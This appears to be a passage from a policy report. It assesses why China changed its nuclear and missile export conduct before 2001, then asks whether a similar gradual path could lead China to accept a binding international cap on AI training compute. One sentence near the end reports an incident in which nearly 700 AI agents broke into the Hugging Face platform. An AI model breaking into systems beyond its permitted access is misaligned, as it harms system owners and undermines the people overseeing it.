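Medeiros argues that American policy did more than anything else to change China's conduct on nuclear and missile exports between 1980 and 2001. The United States offered reactors, satellite launches and better relations, and threatened sanctions and diplomatic ruptures. He calls its influence "major" where China would probably not have changed without it, and "supportive" where it made China move faster or further in a direction it was already taking. He sorts the steps like this:

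- **Major influence:** the promise to respect the missile guidelines.
- **Supportive influence:** early support for nuclear non-proliferation, IAEA membership, the handling of the Algerian reactor, and the growth of the expert community.
- **No influence:** joining the NPT.

If he is right, Chinese commitments should follow American offers and threats, and should weaken when relations worsen. The missile record fits this closely, since China made its promise in exchange for an end to sanctions and probably broke it after the F-16 sale. He also thinks that years of hard bargaining led Chinese officials to see some promises as favours to Washington, which they could withdraw if Washington behaved badly.

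Other governments also put pressure on China. Britain and France, like the United States, made IAEA membership a condition of nuclear trade, though Medeiros says they were following the American lead. Israel had no diplomatic relations with China but had a large military trade with it. It reportedly pressed China over missile sales to the Middle East and probably helped to stop the M-9 sale to Syria. Too little is public to say how much it helped, so the cancellation is weaker evidence of American influence than it first appears.

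The NPT fits worst, as Medeiros accepts by listing it under no influence. By his own account, though, the hope of getting American reactors won the treaty support in China's nuclear industry, which looks like at least a little supportive influence. But those reactors had been on offer since 1985 without bringing China into the treaty, so they can't have been decisive.

Leverage also explains little about the steps Washington did not ask for. Mexico did the most to get China to sign the Latin American protocol, and Deng cut the army for domestic reasons. Of the eleven steps in the table, the United States bargained hard for about three: the export pledges, IAEA membership and the missile promise. Medeiros chose to study nuclear and missile exports partly because American policy had consistently focused on them. This is a sensible way to examine American diplomacy, but it makes American influence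 look larger than it would across China's whole record.

He also sees limits to what pressure could achieve. It worked best where Chinese officials already accepted the rule, and he considers this acceptance fundamental to any lasting change. Pressure could produce a promise on missiles, but it could not convince Chinese officials that selling them was wrong. If he is right, explaining why China kept some promises better than others requires something like learning as well as pressure.

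### Not wanting to stand alone

China claimed to speak for developing countries, so being the only government to oppose something they supported was awkward. If fear of such isolation drove Chinese policy, we would expect China to have joined agreements when it was about to become the last important state outside them.

China's safeguards offer in 1985 and its NPT decision in 1991 both fit a worry about being isolated, because each time China was, or was about to become, the only recognised nuclear power holding out. Gill and Medeiros place the NPT decision within China's effort to repair its image after Tiananmen. The worry about isolation would also explain why China found it easier to resist the missile guidelines. Seven industrial countries had written them and few developing countries had any stake in them, so many other countries also remained outside.

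The best evidence comes from the test ban talks of 1994 to 1996, just after the period this report covers. Gill and Medeiros describe the resulting treaty as the first in which China agreed with other states to cap its own weapons capabilities under verifiable conditions. Chinese weapons scientists and soldiers had deep reservations, but nearly all developing countries and the other nuclear powers wanted the treaty. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan protested about Chinese tests near their borders, and Japan suspended its grant aid to China after a test in May 1995. When China announced in July 1996 that it would stop testing, it said it was partly responding to appeals from non-nuclear states.

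Any government would rather say that than admit it had finished its tests, so the statement alone proves little. The timing suggests that concern for reputation had limited influence. In December 1995, China voted against a General Assembly resolution urging an end to testing. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing, and it continued for six months. Even the material pressure was fairly light, since Japan froze only its grants and not the loans that made up most of its aid.

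The idea that isolation changed China's policy fits its atmospheric tests least well. France moved its tests underground after 1974, which left China as the only country testing in the atmosphere. China still had a use for the tests and continued them until 1980.

China's concern about Taiwan could also outweigh its concern for its reputation. China had reported its arms imports and exports to a United Nations register since the register began. It stopped in 1998 because the United States had listed in the register its arms sales to Taiwan, which China does not accept as a separate state.

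### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The explanations conflict less if each accounts for a different part of China's behavior. What an agreement would require China to give up seems to have determined whether China was willing to consider it. American bargaining best explains the limits on exports, and fear of isolation best explains the timing of several steps. Learning probably mattered least before 1992, though it may help explain why the nuclear promises lasted better than the missile one.

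Better evidence about the NPT debate could change this ranking. Medeiros cites a June 1988 article by Yu Zhiyong in a Chinese journal for the view that the treaty could help keep countries such as Japan from getting nuclear weapons. So at least some Chinese writers saw a security benefit a year before Tiananmen, when China did not yet have an image to repair. But Zhou Enlai had worried about a Japanese bomb as early as 1971, so the article may show only a new way to pursue an old interest, which would be adaptation. Internal papers from 1987 to 1991 could show whether the leaders used such arguments among themselves or talked mainly about loans, reactors and France.

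A full list of China's nuclear and missile exports, including the secret ones, would be just as useful. If officials had learned, risky sales should have fallen even where nobody was watching. If they cared mostly about reputation, they should have stopped the visible sales first and continued the hidden ones. If American pressure was decisive, sales should have fallen where Washington was watching and risen when relations soured. The known evidence on Pakistan counts against learning, because China kept helping it in secret after the pledges, but Pakistan was only one customer and an unusually important one.

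Historians can't yet run these tests properly. The Chinese Foreign Ministry has never opened its files from these years to outside researchers, and the party's records on the main decisions are closed. Many of the American records of the negotiations were still classified when Medeiros wrote. He therefore could not measure how much change a given amount of pressure produced, and he concedes that some changes probably had several causes, each sufficient on its own.

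Medeiros relied heavily on interviews with more than 40 Chinese officials and scholars and more than 30 Americans. Most of the Chinese are unnamed, and many were recalling events from at least ten years earlier. Both groups had reasons to shade their accounts, since American negotiators would like to think their diplomacy worked and Chinese officials would rather say China made up its own mind. Medeiros also worked at a Californian research centre that trained Chinese diplomats, so his favourable view of such exchanges calls for a little caution. The most convincing testimony goes against the speaker's interest. For example, Chinese missile scientists said that American sanctions, which their government had condemned, had made them take the missile guidelines more seriously.

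## Whether the same path could lead to binding limits on AI compute

China's first steps in arms control required little of it, and its AI diplomacy has begun in much the same way. By the end of 2026 China had founded an international AI organization, supported the United Nations' work on AI and opened a dialogue with the United States. None of this limits how many chips China may own or how much computing its companies may put into a model. A binding cap would impose such a limit, and by 1992 China had not accepted any comparable limit on its nuclear weapons.

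### China's AI diplomacy at the end of 2026

The Chinese government set out its position in November 2025 in a State Council Information Office white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, which covers AI alongside outer space and cyberspace. The government wants the United Nations to lead in making rules for all three. It asks for a larger say for developing countries and does not accept rules written by blocs of countries as a substitute for universal ones. On military AI, it calls on major powers to be prudent, insists that weapons remain under human control, and promises that China will not take part in an AI arms race.

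The office proposes no limit on chips or training in its section on military AI, but it objects to "deliberately created sci-tech barriers", which is probably a complaint about American export controls. China could oppose those controls and still accept a cap that applied to everyone, just as it opposed the nuclear monopoly while proposing that all countries give up the bomb. But nothing in the section suggests that China is considering such a cap.

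China's main initiative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, where Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia were among the 29 countries that signed that day, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). By November the organization had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. The Foreign Ministry said the organization would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries, according to the business outlet Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). Capacity building means helping members get more AI, so a cap on compute would fit poorly as the organization's first step.

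The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can impose rules, and both deal only with non-military AI. The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. China supports the UN's work on AI and the United States objects to it, whereas in the 1970s both kept their distance from the world disarmament conference.

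China's AI talks with the United States grew out of trade diplomacy. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The talks left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry announced that week that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

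Five days after Bessent's proposal, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical. The White House used President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". The White House expected the next exchange by November, and the State Council in November.

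Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue that month.

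The two sides described the result differently. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but he did not mention military decisions in that passage (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on guardrails without describing them, and said the leaders had not gone into what superintelligence means. China and the United States had earlier quarreled over undefined words, such as "help" in China's nuclear pledges and "intermediate-range" in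 its missile promise.

The table puts the four questions to each step, with AI in place of weapons.

| Step | Limits China's own AI? | Opens Chinese facilities? | Limits Chinese exports? | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White paper, 2025 | Only by its own promises on military use | No | No | China can revise its policy |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2025–26 | No | No | No | China can stay away |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | Not in its announced aims | Not in its announced aims | Not in its announced aims | Presumably written notice |
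| US–China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | No, but China would have to report some incidents | No | No | China can stop attending |
| Leaders' understanding on military AI, 2026 | Yes, in Bessent's version: a human must take part in major military decisions | No | No | None stated |

All of these are low-commitment steps except perhaps the last, and China had already promised human control of weapons in its white paper a year earlier. The understanding resembles the Latin American protocol of 1973, in which China repeated an existing promise about how it would use its weapons and accepted no limit on their number. Unlike the protocol, however, the understanding is not a treaty.

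### What published proposals would limit

A compute cap can limit the chips a country owns or the computing used to train a single model. Most published proposals focus on the second and measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform.

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose these rules:

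- nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP;
- anyone who wants to use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval and accepts monitoring;
- smaller training runs are free;
- nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

The limit on chips helps enforce the limits on training. At a typical rate of about 400 trillion useful operations a second each, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days but would need almost five years to reach 10^24. Someone could therefore train a fairly small model in secret, but would find it very hard to train one large enough to be forbidden.

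Governments would first have to find the existing chips. Scher and colleagues suggest combining sales records, compulsory reports, intelligence, power consumption data, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then need continuing physical access to the chips, at least until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices to monitor them. An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members, and each country could also check the other's compliance independently. The plan also limits research, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers build more capable systems with the same compute.

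China would give up a good deal. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train its R1 model, four times the proposed maximum. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) proposes a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed compute threshold. Members would then negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce it. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a joint laboratory that alone could develop the most advanced AI, with the benefits shared among member states. China might prefer a share in the leading laboratory to a ban alone,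 but it would have to trust the other members not to control the laboratory or exclude China later.

The terms for leaving would matter more in a compute agreement than they did in the nuclear treaties. A party can leave the NPT on three months' notice, but a country without a bomb usually needs much longer than that to build one. A country with large data centres could finish a big training run in about three months, so the same notice period might leave the other members little time to respond before a new model appeared. They could ask for a year's notice, with inspectors staying on site throughout. That would make the agreement safer but harder for China to join, because it would give up a quick way out.

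### A freeze and an equal ceiling

A hypothetical shows how much the form of a cap could matter to China. Suppose the leading country has 10 units of compute and its follower has 2. These numbers are invented, but their ratio is about the same as one published estimate. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 per cent. Their data covered only some of the world's machines, and the ratio has probably changed since.

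Suppose the leading country has 10 units of compute and the follower has 2. If both freeze their compute, neither has to switch anything off, and the rule is the same for both. But the freeze makes the leader's five-to-one advantage permanent, so the follower loses the chance to catch up, while the leader loses only the chance to extend its lead.

This is close to how Beijing saw the 1963 test ban treaty, which let the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain keep testing underground when China had not yet tested a bomb. A freeze on chips that did not cover research would have a similar gap, because the leader could keep improving its models with better algorithms. The follower could do so too, but it would have less compute for experiments. China rejected a production freeze for the same reason in 1980, when its arsenal was far smaller than the superpowers'.

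An equal ceiling of 8 units, by contrast, requires the leader to give up 2 units at once and lets the follower add 6. If the follower adds one unit a year, it will not reach the ceiling for six years, when it will equal the leader. The table compares these rules with three others.

| Rule | Leader at the start | Follower at the start | Ratio at the start | Most the follower may reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
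| Freeze | 10 | 2 | 5 to 1 | 2 |
| Each side cuts by half | 5 | 1 | 5 to 1 | 1 |
| Equal ceiling of 12 | 10 | 2 | 5 to 1 | 12 |
| Equal ceiling of 8 | 8 | 2 | 4 to 1 | 8 |
| Equal ceiling of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 |

Joining under a ceiling of 8 or 12 is easy for the follower because it would give up nothing at first. China has a long record of accepting rules like this, including those in the Outer Space and Seabed treaties. A ceiling of 8 also fits China's principle that the countries with the most should reduce first.

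The leader has the opposite interest. It would accept a ceiling of 8 only if it thought unlimited development was more dangerous than losing its lead, or if it expected the follower to stay well below 8 anyway. It would be easier to win support in the leading country for a ceiling of 12, which would leave that country a little room to grow. But both countries would then expand for years before either reached the cap, so it would do little to slow AI development now.

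The ceiling also has a weakness that would not show in the first few years. A follower that signs because the ceiling is far above it has not shown that it will stay once it reaches 8 units. At that point the agreement starts to constrain it, and it is strong enough to leave without falling behind. China's nuclear diplomacy gives some reason to worry about this. In 1982 China named a 50 per cent cut by the superpowers as its condition for joining nuclear disarmament, then dropped the figure when the superpowers began to discuss it.

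An equal ceiling is also less attractive if the follower can't buy the chips to reach it. If export controls kept the follower at 3 units of compute, a ceiling of 8 would still let the leader have almost three times as much. China would therefore have a reason to ask for access to chips as part of the deal. In November 2026, however, the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad.

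The plan by Scher and colleagues is closest to the last row, because its limit on training is low enough to bind both countries. But both could keep using their chips to run existing models, so the country with five times as many chips could run about five times as many copies of a similar model. China might accept this more readily than a freeze, since neither country could use a larger stock of chips to train a much stronger model, but it would still have reason to worry about what the other country could do with the extra copies.

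### The case for gradual entry

No country has yet gone from AI talks to a binding compute cap, so the case that China would do so gradually is mostly inferred from its nuclear diplomacy. Some analysts and officials support parts of that case. Scher and colleagues, for example, outline a staged plan that starts from present conditions and builds up to their full agreement.

China took its seat in Geneva in 1980 with almost no arms control specialists and trained them because its delegates needed instructions. The incident channel could create expertise in a similar way. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and would probably need dedicated technical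 staff. Officials who did this work would learn what the companies were training and where, and they would need the same information to enforce a cap on compute.

Early agreements could also set a precedent for inspection. China helped negotiate the chemical weapons convention in the 1980s without knowing how intrusive the final rules would be. China's State Council Information Office says that the country had received 701 inspections under the convention by the end of 2024, more than any other member, and that 508 of them were at civilian industrial sites. This record makes it hard for China to claim that foreign inspectors should never enter commercial plants, though it could argue that AI data centres are more sensitive than chemical works.

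Concern for its reputation might also push China towards accepting a cap. China joined the NPT when it was about to become the only recognised nuclear power outside it, and it now presents itself as the champion of international AI rules. If most developing countries came to support a compute cap, China would find it awkward to be among the few opponents. For now, many of those countries want more compute, and China has promised to help them develop AI. They might accept a cap that was the same for every country and far above their present level, because it would bind only the richest countries.

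Side benefits are the hardest part of the argument to judge. The prospect of American reactors helped bring China into the IAEA and led it to promise safeguards on its nuclear exports. Advanced chips seem to be the closest equivalent. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November 2026 that the Nvidia H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own chip industry. If he is right, China may not concede much for more H200s. It might concede more for better chips, or for the equipment to make them, but the United States is less likely to offer either.

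Bessent had an interest in presenting American controls as successful, so his account of Chinese demand calls for some caution. China's objections to the new American rules suggest that it still values access to foreign compute. But the two governments kept export controls out of their September talks, even though that was the subject on which they could most easily have traded access to compute for restraint.

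If China did move gradually, the sequence might look like this:

1. It reports serious AI incidents to the United States, as the two governments have agreed in principle.
2. It exchanges methods for testing advanced models, as Bessent expects.
3. It gives notice of its largest training runs, much as it notifies Russia of ballistic missile launches under an existing agreement.
4. It opens a few data centres of its choice to inspectors, following the model of its 1988 safeguards agreement.
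5. It accepts an equal ceiling well above its present compute.
6. It accepts a cap that stops its own developers from training larger models, with inspection of every large data centre.

The first four steps would not limit China's compute or require it to open any facility it had not chosen. They would be useful practice, but would not be enough to verify a cap. A country that lists its own data centres can leave some out, and inspectors who check only the listed ones will not find the rest.

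The fifth step may be easier to verify than it sounds. Inspectors do not need an exact count to be confident that a country with 2 units is below a ceiling of 8. Chip sales, satellite pictures and power consumption might be enough. They would need a more accurate count as the country approached the ceiling, so inspections could become more thorough over several years. The leader, however, would be at the ceiling from the first day, and its rivals would want to check it closely from the start. The United States would then have to accept intrusive inspection before China did, which American politicians may not like.

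The sixth step is much harder than the others because China would have to limit its own development and let others verify that it was doing so. Its record up to 1992 includes no example of doing both.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

By 1992, after two decades of growing participation in arms control, China had joined the NPT and many smaller agreements, but no treaty capped its arsenal, and none does today. This is a fair reason to doubt that many small steps on AI would lead to a cap on compute.

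China did later accept binding limits on other things. It signed the test ban in 1996 and ratified the chemical weapons convention the next year. These agreements suggest that participation can lead to real restraint, but also that China is more willing to give up a type of weapon, or a way of improving one, than to limit the size of the force it relies on most. Its willingness to limit compute would therefore depend largely on whether Chinese leaders come to see compute as one industrial input among many or as the basis of their security. If they see it as the basis of their security, China's record on warheads is a better guide to what it would accept than these two treaties are.

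The NPT also gave China privileged status as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, which made joining more attractive. A compute treaty with the same limit for everyone would not give China a comparable privilege, but negotiators could add one by offering it special decision-making power, such as a seat on the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose.

Formal equality with the United States might tempt China, but it would have to explain the arrangement to the countries it claims to represent. In 1971 Qiao Guanhua promised that China would never join a club of nuclear powers, and the 2025 white paper still rejects rules made by exclusive groups. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in China's *Economic Daily*, complains that developing countries are badly underrepresented in AI governance. But China accepted a privileged position in the NPT after denouncing the treaty for years, and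 it has a permanent seat on the Security Council. So such objections would probably not stop it from joining an AI council, although it might insist on United Nations approval.

Time is a more serious difficulty. China joined the NPT more than 20 years after taking its UN seat, whereas AI systems can change greatly in a few months. A compute cap also becomes looser as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, the same amount of compute would go eight times as far after three years and about a million times as far after 20. Real progress need not be this regular, but a cap that took decades to negotiate would almost certainly be too high by the time it came into force.

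Some of the recent steps have been much faster. China signed the agreement on its AI organization in July 2026 and ratified it less than four months later. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel within a week of Bessent's proposal. But these steps required few concessions from China, and the nuclear record suggests that steps that require more take longer. China promised in 1983 to put its nuclear exports under safeguards but did not publish regulations on those exports until 1997.

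A frightening incident could speed up an agreement. Within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Moscow and Washington had agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban. AI has already caused smaller alarms, including one mentioned by VOA in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. But China had no part in negotiating the test ban and spent decades opposing it. It might respond the same way to a cap that American and allied officials drafted quickly after an emergency.

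A gradual approach could produce better-trained officials, but it could also make inspection harder. Scher and colleagues think verification is practical now because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. They warn that the chips may spread and the supply chain may become less concentrated. China's effort to build its own chips is part of that change.

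Chips are also commercial goods, unlike warheads. The same kinds of chips can be used to train a dangerous model, recommend videos or help design a drug. In the 1980s China could keep its export pledges by turning away some foreign customers, but a tight compute cap would affect a large part of its own economy. Nuclear safeguards count material with both civil and military uses, but they are only a partial comparison because they do not limit how many power reactors a country may build.

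China has, however, accepted a binding cap on commercial goods before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and it let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of them per person a year delay the cuts by ten years. China stayed out at first. It joined in June 1991, the year it also decided to join the NPT, after richer countries had agreed to a fund that would help developing countries pay for the change. Like the follower under the equal ceiling, China had room to grow at the start, and it also received money and technology.

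The comparison is encouraging but limited. Chemical companies could develop substitutes for the banned substances, whereas AI developers have no obvious substitute for compute. The chemicals also had little military value. Compliance was imperfect. In 2019 scientists traced a large share of an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned chemical to eastern China, though the emissions later fell. They could detect the chemical from other countries by measuring the air there, but no one can detect a training run that way.

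China's position in world politics has also changed. It had little part in writing most of the agreements it joined before 1992, so its main choice was whether to accept them. It can now set up its own organization and invite others to join. If it dislikes a compute treaty that Western governments propose, it can pursue the subject there instead. Chinese officials could also cite that organization as proof that they take AI governance seriously while avoiding more demanding commitments elsewhere.

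A country that founds an organization can also find it harder to abandon its rules. China would be more embarrassed to ignore rules made in Shanghai than to reject rules made in Washington. It would be better placed to argue for an equal ceiling, since it could consult members with little compute before the text was fixed. But this would work only if the organization took up the issue and the United States accepted the result, and there is little sign of either.

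The lack of an American offer may be the biggest difference from the 1980s, when the United States repeatedly asked China for nuclear and missile promises and had something to give in return. In September 2026, The Straits Times reported that Trump was reluctant to add new AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of that month's summit may be close to the most that the relationship allows. He told a panel that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation difficult. He still thinks the dialogue has some value for building confidence, according to VOA.

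An equal ceiling on compute would require the most from the country that is ahead. Unless the United States is willing to accept a limit on American developers, China can support AI safety in general without having to decide whether it would accept a limit on Chinese developers.
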